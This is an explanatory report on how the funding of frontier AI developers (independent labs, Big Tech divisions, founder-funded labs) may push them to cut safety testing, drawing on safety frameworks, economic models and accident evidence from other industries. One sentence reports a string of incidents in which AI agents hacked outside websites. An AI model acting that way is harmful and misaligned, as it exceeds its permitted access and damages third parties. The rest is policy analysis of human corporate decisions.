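# Funding Models and the Pressure to Cut Safety Corners in Frontier AI

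## Who pays for frontier AI, and what counts as cutting a safety corner?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable current general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build them, because each generation needs vast numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and highly paid researchers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion from investors in a single funding round that closed in spring 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026 and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

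These companies also test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and they largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Tests take time, and a model earns nothing while they delay its release. A lab might therefore hurry if it must raise money again next year, if its parent company is losing customers to a rival, or if its owner badly wants to win.

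### Three ways to pay for a model

An independent lab is a developer that is not part of a larger business and is funded by investors and its own sales. OpenAI is the largest that is still private. Three companies supplied $110 billion of its $122 billion in funding: Amazon $50 billion, the chip maker Nvidia $30 billion and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion. Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that the listing will not happen in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anthropic is also independent but has been listed since 19 November 2026. Mistral, a much smaller French lab, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

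A Big Tech division is an AI unit inside a company that earns most of its money from other products. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earns most of its money from advertising, as does Meta. Microsoft, which sells software and cloud computing, made a net profit of $133.7 billion in the year to 30 June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). That is more than OpenAI raised in its record funding round. A division inside such a company gets a budget from its parent and does not have to court outside investors, though the parent may still need to. In June 2026 Alphabet planned to raise $80 billion for AI, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, the Miami Herald reported.

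A founder-funded lab gets most of its money from one wealthy founder or from a business the founder controls. Elon Musk's xAI fits this description better now than it used to. One of its investors told the finance magazine IFR that it once depended on raising capital repeatedly. It then merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has far better access to capital. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the merger to 2 February 2026.

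DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has moved the other way. Its early funding came from the profits of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs. Its first outside round closed in June 2026 at more than $7 billion, with Liang putting in a controlling share and the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). By late November, it had raised nearly $16 billion in a second round, whose investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors listed in company registers. As of December 2026, "founder-led" describes DeepSeek more accurately than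 "founder-funded", but it stays in the founder-funded group here because most of its history, and most of the evidence about its conduct, predates its outside funding.

| Developer (December 2026) | Funding model | Who supplies the money | Who can withhold it | Who can overrule management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent, private | Investors and its own sales | Investors, at the next round | The OpenAI Foundation |
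| Anthropic | Independent, listed | Shareholders, cloud partners and its own sales | Buyers of new shares; customers | A trust that elects most of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | Alphabet | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board; its two founders hold most votes |
| Meta | Big Tech division | Meta's advertising business | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody: Zuckerberg holds most votes |
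| Microsoft | Big Tech division | Microsoft's software and cloud business | Microsoft's management | A board that ordinary shareholders elect |
| xAI | Founder-funded | SpaceX | Musk | Nobody: Musk elects most of the board |
| DeepSeek | Founder-funded, with outside money since June 2026 | Liang and outside investors | Liang; investors, at the next round | Liang, who also runs it |
| Mistral | Independent, private | Investors and its own sales | Investors, at the next round | Its shareholders |

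Investors cannot simply take back money they have already paid in, so "withhold" in the table means refusing the next instalment. An investor who sells shares in a listed company gets cash from another investor, not from the company. The sale hurts the lab only indirectly, by lowering the share price, which makes it more expensive for the lab to issue new shares and pay staff.

The last column does not follow the funding models. Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang each run their company and also hold the power to overrule its management, yet Meta is a Big Tech company and the other two labs are founder-funded. At the two big American independent labs, a body with its own mission has authority over management, at least on paper. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the operating company and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. According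 to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. If some labs turn out to be more careful than others, the reason could be mainly who controls them rather than who funds them.

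### Rivals that own parts of each other

The rows of the table also overlap, because by now largely the same companies back OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when its shares began trading, according to the final prospectus cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon and Google both sell models that compete with Claude. Microsoft also bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, and it already owned about 25% of OpenAI in June 2026, down from 27% the previous October. Nvidia and Amazon have invested in both labs.

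Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can use them to order or stop a launch. Their contracts with Anthropic probably matter more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Spread evenly, that is roughly $27 billion a year. These commitments make delay expensive, because Anthropic must keep paying while a model is being tested. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic had warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first, and had called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate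 or mitigate".

Money also flows in the other direction. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its revenue, and $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11%, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That is more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, or from search and advertising. A parent company that gets this much of its revenue from an independent lab has a reason to want the lab to keep growing, whatever its own AI division does.

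Cross-ownership could also reduce the pressure to race somewhat. If a dollar of value moves from Gemini to Claude, Google recovers about thirteen cents through its shares in Anthropic. This reduces Google's loss, but Google still has good reason to compete.

Anthropic and xAI were both private labs at the start of 2026. Anthropic now has a share price of its own, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June and raised $85 billion. A finding about "private labs" from 2024 or 2025 may therefore describe a company that is no longer private, so the date of each episode matters.

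### What the companies promise

Judging whether a lab has cut a safety corner requires a standard to compare its conduct against. For most of these companies, the best standard is the safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

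Most frameworks use thresholds. OpenAI's, for example, has a level called "High" for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. The company runs tests before release, compares the results with the thresholds, and is then supposed to act on them.

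The promises differ a good deal in strength. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Either kind of promise is a pause commitment. Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and METR counted it among those with no conditions for halting development. A court or a journalist could hold Meta to its commitment, but it is hard to see how xAI could break its own, because "may" does not oblige the company to do anything.

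California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework may be an offence. Developers may still change their frameworks, and even weaken them, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The second important document is the system card, which some companies call a model card. A company customarily publishes it on the day it releases a model, and reports how it tested the model, what the tests found and which safeguards it added. The company chooses what goes into the card, so it isn't an audit, but without one outsiders can hardly tell whether the company ran the tests.

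### Six ways to fall short

Cutting a safety corner, in the sense used from here on, means shortening, skipping, overriding or failing to disclose a safety step that the company had promised or normally takes. In practice it takes one of these forms:

- Testers get less time than they had for earlier models of similar importance, say days where they used to get weeks.
- The system card comes out after the model does, or never, or leaves out tests that the company ran on previous models.
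- Managers override an internal review. The people responsible for safety advise against a release or ask for more time, and the release goes ahead on schedule.
- The company rewrites a promise so that it demands less.
- Staff or computing power that the company had set aside for safety work goes to products instead. This one is slow and hard to date, and a company can deny it by relabelling teams.
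- The model goes out with a serious defect that the company already knew about and had not fixed or disclosed.

Anyone can check for a late system card or a rewritten framework by comparing dates and archived web pages. Other forms of corner-cutting mostly become public because an employee talks, a lawsuit forces the release of documents, or the company admits to them. As a result, a lab that journalists follow closely, or one that reports its own mistakes at length, will look worse than a quiet lab that behaves the same way.

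Because the definition measures each company against its own promises and habits, a company that promises little has little to break. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, are not among METR's twelve, so a clean record from either would not show how careful it is. A comparison of funding models needs to consider both how high each lab sets its standard and whether the lab falls below it.

### When a revision is not a retreat

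Companies also have good reasons to change their rules. The science of testing is young, some early thresholds were badly drawn, and all twelve frameworks provide for updates. Some signs help distinguish an honest revision from a weakened promise. An honest revision tends to come before a model gets close to the old limit. It is based on something the company has learned about the risk rather than on what competitors are doing, and it usually replaces any safeguard it removes.

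OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is cutting a safety corner. Its first framework, from December 2023, listed four categories of risk to score before release: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion, meaning the risk that a model might change people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards. In August 2024 it scored GPT-4o "medium" on persuasion, one level below the score that would have blocked release. In April 2025 it published a second version of the framework without the persuasion category. OpenAI said it would handle the problem by other means, including rules against using its tools for political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

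On balance, the change weakened a promise, because a check that could have blocked a launch no longer can. It removed the category after a model had come within one step of the limit, and the replacement measures work mostly after release. There is still a fair case for the change, since persuasion is hard to measure in a laboratory, its harms build up slowly across many users, and a usage rule may suit it better than a test before launch. The weakening does not show that money was the motive.

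The other frameworks also don't help to establish a link between a lab's funding and what its framework covers. Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent company, went the opposite way and added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. But in METR's comparison, neither Meta nor Microsoft covers persuasion, though their labs also have rich parents. Anthropic does not cover it either.

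### Eight companies and too many differences

The same puzzle arises across the whole table. The eight developers differ not only in funding but also in leaders, products, home country, age and race position, meaning whether they lead, match or trail their rivals in the capability of their models. Even if each of these five traits had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, four times the number of developers.

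Chance alone can produce patterns in a group this small. Suppose someone ranked the eight labs from most to least careful and funding had no effect. The two founder-funded labs would still take the bottom two places one time in 28, and both would fall in the bottom three about one time in nine. If they did come last, funding would be only one possible reason. Another is that both started in 2023, years after OpenAI and DeepMind, and had to catch up. Race position is also hard to establish. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead might be fleeting.

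A company's attitude to safety can also shape its funding and governance. Anthropic's founders set up their trust because they already worried about safety. If Anthropic then behaves carefully, the trust may be the cause, or the founders' concern may explain both the trust and the careful behaviour. Investors also choose which companies to fund, and those who care only about speed can put their money elsewhere.

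The better comparisons follow one company through a change in its funding, since its leaders and habits stay roughly the same. Examples are xAI before and after February 2026, DeepSeek before and after June, and Anthropic before and after its listing. Each comparison still provides limited evidence. As of early December 2026, Anthropic has been a listed company for only about two weeks. If it becomes more or less cautious in 2027, its shareholders will be only one possible explanation, because by September a string of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside websites had already led Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk publicly of slowing down.

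## How could the source of money make a developer less careful?

With only eight companies to compare, it helps to work out beforehand how each funding model should affect a lab's caution. Money could affect a launch in four ways. A lab may run short of cash, or its managers may need its valuation or share price to keep rising. The company may have less to lose from an accident than the people it would harm. And those who would refuse a risky launch may lack the power to do so. Economists have built formal models relevant to all four, mostly for start-ups, factories and power plants, and they do not all predict that the same kind of company will be the least careful.

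### Running short of cash

A lab that postpones a launch still has bills for salaries and computing power, but it waits longer for the revenue that would help pay for them. A lab with large reserves can cover the gap, but one with three months of money left has to persuade investors to supply more before it runs out.

Investors in young companies often pay in stages so that they can stop if the project disappoints. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) showed how this tempts the entrepreneur into "window dressing", making short-term results look better than they are so that the investor keeps paying.

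Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, concludes that founders who are short of money would inflate early results the most. A founder who will lose the job if early results are poor has a reason to inflate them, for instance with steep discounts that pull sales forward. A generous exit payment removes the temptation because the founder then loses little from bad news. But a founder who is short of money can't afford to promise one, since too little would be left to repay the investors, so the temptation remains. The same problem arises when investors are deciding on the next instalment of funding. Laux expects more manipulation in fields where outsiders struggle to judge performance, and gives AI as an example.

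Laux's model does not directly predict unsafe launches, because the manipulation it describes leaves the product unchanged. It is still relevant to safety because a new AI model is probably the most impressive thing a lab can show investors. If three more weeks of tests would delay the launch until after investors decide, cutting the tests serves the same purpose as the discounts. The pressure on an independent lab should therefore peak before a funding round closes and ease afterwards. A Big Tech division should face little of this pressure while its parent has money to spare, as should a founder-funded lab while the founder is able and willing to keep funding it.

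A shortage of cash can also make a company more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because its profits are too low or because an accident bankrupts it. If low profits are the bigger threat, the company spends less on safety than its limited assets alone would explain. If accidents are the bigger threat, it may spend more than a rich company would, because its owners also stand to lose all their future profits. Labs that lose billions of dollars a year look more like the first case. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024.

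### Keeping the valuation up

Managers with plenty of cash may still worry about what investors think of them. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice a company's future to make the current year look good, even when investors know what is going on. Many economists in the 1980s had doubted that concern about investors' opinions could do much damage, because they expected investors to notice such a sacrifice and the share price to fall.

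In Stein's model, investors can't observe a company's true prospects, so they forecast them from current earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings next year, for example by skimping on customer service, and investors can't see them do it. Investors expect some of this, so they discount the earnings that companies report. If one manager reported honestly, investors would discount those lower earnings too and undervalue the company. Managers therefore keep inflating earnings even though investors aren't fooled, and their companies still lose the larger future earnings.

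The model also gives the size of the loss. Managers go on taking earnings from next year until the last extra dollar today costs

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year. Here r is the return investors require, π is the share of their stock that managers expect to sell soon, and α is the weight investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. If π is zero, managers stop at 1 + r, which is best for the company. Take some invented values: r = 10%, π = 10% and α = 0.2. Managers would then give up about $1.47 next year to show one more dollar today, when they should give up no more than $1.10.

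π need not refer to managers' own sales. It also rises when the company will soon have to issue new shares, and falls when it has enough cash to invest without them. A lab that is short of money therefore feels the valuation channel more strongly too.

This argument applies only loosely to frontier AI. Stein pointed out that current earnings reveal little about a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet, which makes α small. But investors also look at things other than earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how companies shift their effort between growth and profit margins, depending on which the stock market rewards. If investors reward a lab for having the best model, the lab could try to release models sooner, rather than raise current earnings, even if that hurts it later.

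Stein's result also requires that outsiders can't see the sacrifice. If the model also applies to AI developers, the cuts should fall mainly on the safety work that is hardest to see, such as the time testers get, and less on system cards.

A private independent lab faces this pressure at each funding round, and a listed one faces it every trading day. Stein considered what happens when a biotechnology company merges with a mature business. The mature business's cash spares the researchers from raising money, but its shareholders watch current earnings closely, and managers may take funds from research to satisfy them. An AI division could get the same protection from its parent company and face the same risk of losing funds. A founder-funded lab without outside shareholders avoids the problem until it sells shares to outsiders, as Musk's SpaceX did in June.

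Michael Jensen, whose view Stein was disputing, thought pressure from investors was healthy because it stopped managers from wasting money. Such pressure could also make a lab safer, since investors who fear an expensive accident might punish it for rushing. Whether they do depends on what they can see and what they think an accident would cost.

### How much the company can lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies that might cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same as if the damage had been $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

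Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident and L the harm. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company that is indifferent to risk and has assets W, less than L, minimises x + p(x)W instead. If W is half of L, a safety measure must lower the probability of an accident twice as much to be worth the money to the company as it must to be worth it to society. In this model, companies with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

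Shavell found that the problem is milder when companies are liable only for negligence. A company that has taken proper care then owes nothing, so even one with fairly little money has good reason to be careful. This may help less with frontier AI, where it is hard to say how many weeks of testing count as proper care.

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) found that a company close to bankruptcy may even take too much care, because the money it spends on safety would otherwise go to accident victims. This effect is small for very unlikely accidents. Companies can also choose how much they have to lose. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008), an entrepreneur short of cash borrows from lenders who have first claim on the assets, so that less remains for victims. A lab that financed its data centres with secured loans would lower its W in the same way.

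A division has an advantage here if courts can reach its parent's assets. One of Shavell's remedies is to hold parent companies liable for what their subsidiaries do, provided the parent has assets and can control the subsidiary. Another is to require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can keep poorer companies out of an activity they should be allowed to pursue.

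Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which frontier developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he judged that the Big Tech companies easily could, that many of the start-ups plausibly could not, and that OpenAI's case was uncertain. Those figures are out of date. Anthropic alone raised more than $100 billion in November 2026, and NPR put its market value above $1 trillion. The gap between the biggest independent developers and Big Tech's AI divisions in their ability to survive a $20 billion accident has largely closed, though it remains for Mistral.

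However, most of an independent lab's market value consists of profits that investors expect from AI, and a serious accident could destroy that value just when victims needed the money. Alphabet and Meta would still have their advertising revenue. On the other hand, an independent lab's owners could lose far more in an accident than the damages a court awarded, which gives them a strong reason to avoid one. At founder-funded labs, limited liability normally protects the founder's personal fortune, so that fortune counts towards W only if the founder would use it to rescue the company.

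Trout himself expected other pressures to matter more, including the race for market share. He asked readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident, and doubted that Altman or Musk would behave much differently.

### Who can refuse a launch

The first three channels affect what a company wants to do, while the fourth concerns people inside the company who disagree. A safety team that finds a problem can delay a launch only if someone with authority supports the delay and can withstand the opposition that follows.

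Even Anthropic's trust, which appoints four of the seven directors, can be dissolved by all seven co-founders acting together with a majority of the voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over holding a model back for a couple of months. The trust therefore has the power to refuse only as long as at least one co-founder, or enough of the shareholders, support it.

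Refusing also requires information. Laux argues that investors' right to replace a founder is worth little if the founder can distort the results they rely on. The same is true of a board's power to refuse if the board sees only a summary of the safety tests. Managers who expect a refusal have a reason to make the summary reassuring, and a stricter board gives them a stronger reason.

An independent lab has no single owner, so it can give the final say to a body committed to its mission. When a lab is a division of a larger company, the parent company has the final say. It may stop a launch to protect its older products, or order one that the division's own researchers oppose. In a founder-funded lab, the founder usually decides alone, so refusing to launch is either very easy or impossible, depending on what the founder wants.

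### When does waiting pay?

The first three channels fit into one rule. A company that cares only about its own money should delay a launch for more tests if

**Δp × min(L, W) > w × c + F**

Δp is how much the extra tests lower the probability of an accident. L is the harm the accident would cause, W is what the company can lose, and min(L, W) is the smaller of the two. On the right, w is the number of weeks of delay, c is the cost of each week, and F is the penalty from investors, such as worse terms in a funding round or a lower share price.

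The following numbers are invented. Suppose four weeks of tests would lower the probability of a $100 billion accident by two percentage points, so Δp = 0.02, L = $100 billion and w = 4. An independent lab has W = $50 billion and loses $0.15 billion for each week of delay. A division's parent has W = $2,000 billion, and each week of delay costs it $0.2 billion because the new model would go into more products.

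| Developer | Investor penalty (F) | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no funding round open | $0 | $1.0bn | $0.6bn | Wait |
| Independent, funding round open | $1bn | $1.0bn | $1.6bn | Launch |
| Division, mild reaction from investors | $1bn | $2.0bn | $1.8bn | Wait |
| Division, stronger reaction | $2bn | $2.0bn | $2.8bn | Launch |

Either kind of company can be more careful. The division gains twice as much by waiting, because it would pay for the whole accident and the independent could pay for only half. But the independent waits when it isn't raising money, and the division launches if its shareholders are impatient enough. A founder-funded lab with the same W and c as the independent, and no outside investors, would always behave as in the first row.

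The independent stops waiting once the penalty F exceeds $0.4 billion, and the division once it exceeds $1.2 billion. Those thresholds are 0.8% of what the independent can lose but only 0.06% of what the division's parent can lose. The gain from waiting can never exceed Δp × L, however rich the parent is, but a given percentage fall in the share price costs a larger company more. If F grows in proportion to a company's size, being large is a disadvantage.

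That only matters if managers treat a fall in the share price as a real loss. Shareholders who don't sell lose nothing from a temporary dip, provided the company isn't issuing shares. By Stein's logic, the parent's F should then be much smaller than the dip in its market value. An independent developer in the middle of a funding round, however, is selling shares at whatever price investors offer that week.

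The size of the accident also matters. For any harm below $50 billion, W does not affect the comparison, and both companies count the damage in full. If L were $5,000 billion, the independent company would still gain only $1.0 billion by waiting, while the division would gain $40 billion and would wait in both of its rows. The argument that a rich parent company makes a lab safer is therefore strongest for the largest disasters.

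### What the rule leaves out

In the example, half of the harm from an accident at the independent lab falls on people it can't compensate. A company that follows the rule ignores that harm. Companies may also escape paying for harm they could afford, because a court can't always trace damage to one developer. Insurance covers little of this unpaid harm. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Governments tend to step in after a disaster, which helps the victims but gives companies less reason to prevent the next one.

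The rule is too pessimistic about everyday failures, because customers will pay to avoid them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear the costs when it misbehaves, so the developer can charge them more for a safer model. Competition among those companies generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. However, the analysis does not cover catastrophic risks, and customers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers.

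The rule also treats the company as a single person. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, NPR reported, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $1 billion on paper. They would also lose heavily from an accident. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first trading day, and people who are about to sell care about today's price for the same reason Stein's managers do. Managers often stay in a post for only a few years, so a rare accident will probably happen when someone else is in charge. Amodei said at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe.

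Finally, nobody knows Δp, so a company acts on what its leaders believe about the danger. Trout expects overconfidence to be common among the founders of young companies that have never seen a disaster in their industry. In the example, the company launches in all four rows of the table if its leaders believe that the tests lower the risk by one percentage point instead of two, and delays in all four if they believe the reduction is four points.

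## What do other industries show about money and safety?

Frontier AI is too young and has too few companies to show whether a shortage of cash or pressure from shareholders makes developers less careful. Airlines, factories and mines offer better evidence because governments have counted their accidents for decades. Even there, the effect of money is hard to isolate. A badly managed company may be both poor and dangerous, and a fast-growing one may be short of cash and full of inexperienced workers. Accidents also cost money, so a company may be poor because it is unsafe. The most useful studies avoid these problems.

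### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) in the previous year. An accident can't reduce the previous year's profits, so its costs can't explain any link between the two. Rose also accounted for flight length, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the improvement in air safety over time.

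An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate falls just short of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. The link therefore probably doesn't just reflect managers who are good at both profits and safety.

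The effect seemed strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. The accident data were too limited to prove that the groups differed, but reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 did. Small airlines had 4–8% fewer reported incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, while large airlines had more when their profits were higher. Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the aviation regulator might watch them more closely. If AI developers behave similarly, a bad financial year would affect safety more at Mistral than at OpenAI.

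### How a tax holiday isolates the effect of cash

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when the study compared each workplace only with itself across years.

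Ideally, a researcher would take two identical companies, give one of them money at random and count the injuries at both. A US law of 2004 came fairly close to this. For a limited time, companies could bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought home $312 billion. Cohn and Wardlaw used the windfall in four steps:

1. They picked out workplaces whose parent company had earned foreign profits in 2001–2003 and so could benefit from the law.
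2. They matched each one with a similar workplace whose parent had no foreign profits.
3. They measured how the injury rate in each group changed between 2002–2003 and 2005–2006.
4. They subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first.

The last step removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general improvement in safety. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

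**effect = (after − before, with windfall) − (after − before, without windfall)**

The injury rate fell by about 2.4% more in the group with the windfall. The windfall was small, about 4% of the parent companies' assets. Scaling this result up to a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow gives a fall of 8.7%, assuming the companies could spend all their foreign profits at home.

The method works only if injury rates in both groups would have changed in the same way without the law. The rates had moved almost identically beforehand, which supports this assumption. However, when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces only within the same industry, just one of their two statistical methods still gave a significant result. They also repeated the analysis with two other events.

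| Event | Workplaces affected | Effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Parent had foreign profits | More cash, 8.7% fewer injuries | Size of the windfall is an estimate |
| Credit crisis, 2008 | Parent had a lot of debt falling due | Less cash, 11.9% more injuries | The two groups were already on different paths |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil | More cash, 8.4% fewer injuries | Only 19 companies affected |

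None of the three would be convincing alone. But they affected largely different companies, so separate errors are unlikely to have produced the same answer each time.

Other studies also link financial pressure to worse safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened when companies broke the conditions of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs. McManus and Schaur, in *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, found that growing Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007 raised injury rates in competing US industries, particularly at smaller workplaces. They argue that firms at risk of closing shift resources from safety to productivity.

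This evidence supports the claim that an independent lab is more likely to cut corners when it runs short of money, but it doesn't show that a lab with plenty of money will be careful.

### When money arrives with a boom

When the price of a metal rises, the mines that produce it earn more cash, but each hour of lost production also costs them more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world prices to test which effect was stronger at US metal mines. Price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, but shocks that brought in cash without making production more valuable lowered injury rates.

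The large AI developers of 2026 look more like mines in a price boom than companies with a tax windfall. Investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic so much money because they expect huge demand for AI, and the same demand makes each week of delay more costly. Google and Microsoft face that cost too. Their AI divisions have rich parent companies and so aren't short of cash, but they are still tempted to launch while customers are eager to buy.

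### Just enough to satisfy investors

Stock market analysts forecast what each listed company will earn per share, and a company's share price can fall sharply if its earnings are even slightly below the forecast. eBay's shares fell 22% after the company missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked at companies that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents. Managers at many of these companies had probably strained to meet it.

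In a sample of 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, those that met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts had roughly 12% more injuries than the others, according to Caskey and Ozel's summary of their research, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The extra injuries were associated with higher output per worker and with cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies that depended on government contracts.

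These companies weren't randomly assigned to land just above their forecasts, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. But a study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a similar pattern, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and each 10% deviation from the profit target went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This complicates Rose's finding, since an airline with terrible results could be fairly safe. It suggests that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when a little more effort could still satisfy investors. For an AI lab, that could be the month before a funding round or a results announcement.

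A US experiment seemed to offer stronger proof. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, lifted restrictions on short selling for a randomly chosen third of the companies in a trial. Short sellers bet that a share price will fall, so their attention puts managers under pressure. *Short-selling pressure and workplace safety* (Qian, Crilly and colleagues, 2023) found that this pressure increased injuries. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the increase at 10%. A second study of the trial, *Capital market frictions and human capital investment*, also found more injuries, especially at companies that were short of money or in competitive industries.

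The two injury studies are suggestive at best, even though random selection should make their evidence the most reliable of all. Researchers have credited the trial with many indirect effects. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2023) re-examined such claims and showed that choices about which companies to include and how to analyse them can produce statistically significant results even when there is no real effect. An effect on injuries would be very indirect, because the rule change would first have to worry managers, who would then have to neglect safety.

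### Leaving the stock market, and joining it

In a private equity buyout, an investment fund buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. If the company was listed, its shares stop trading. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) examined buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. It compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after.

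Injuries per employee fell by 11–15% relative to the comparison group. The fall began in the second year, as expected if new working practices took time to have an effect. The new owners might have underreported injuries, so Cohn and colleagues also checked the results of surprise inspections. The chance that inspectors would find a serious violation fell by at least 22%.

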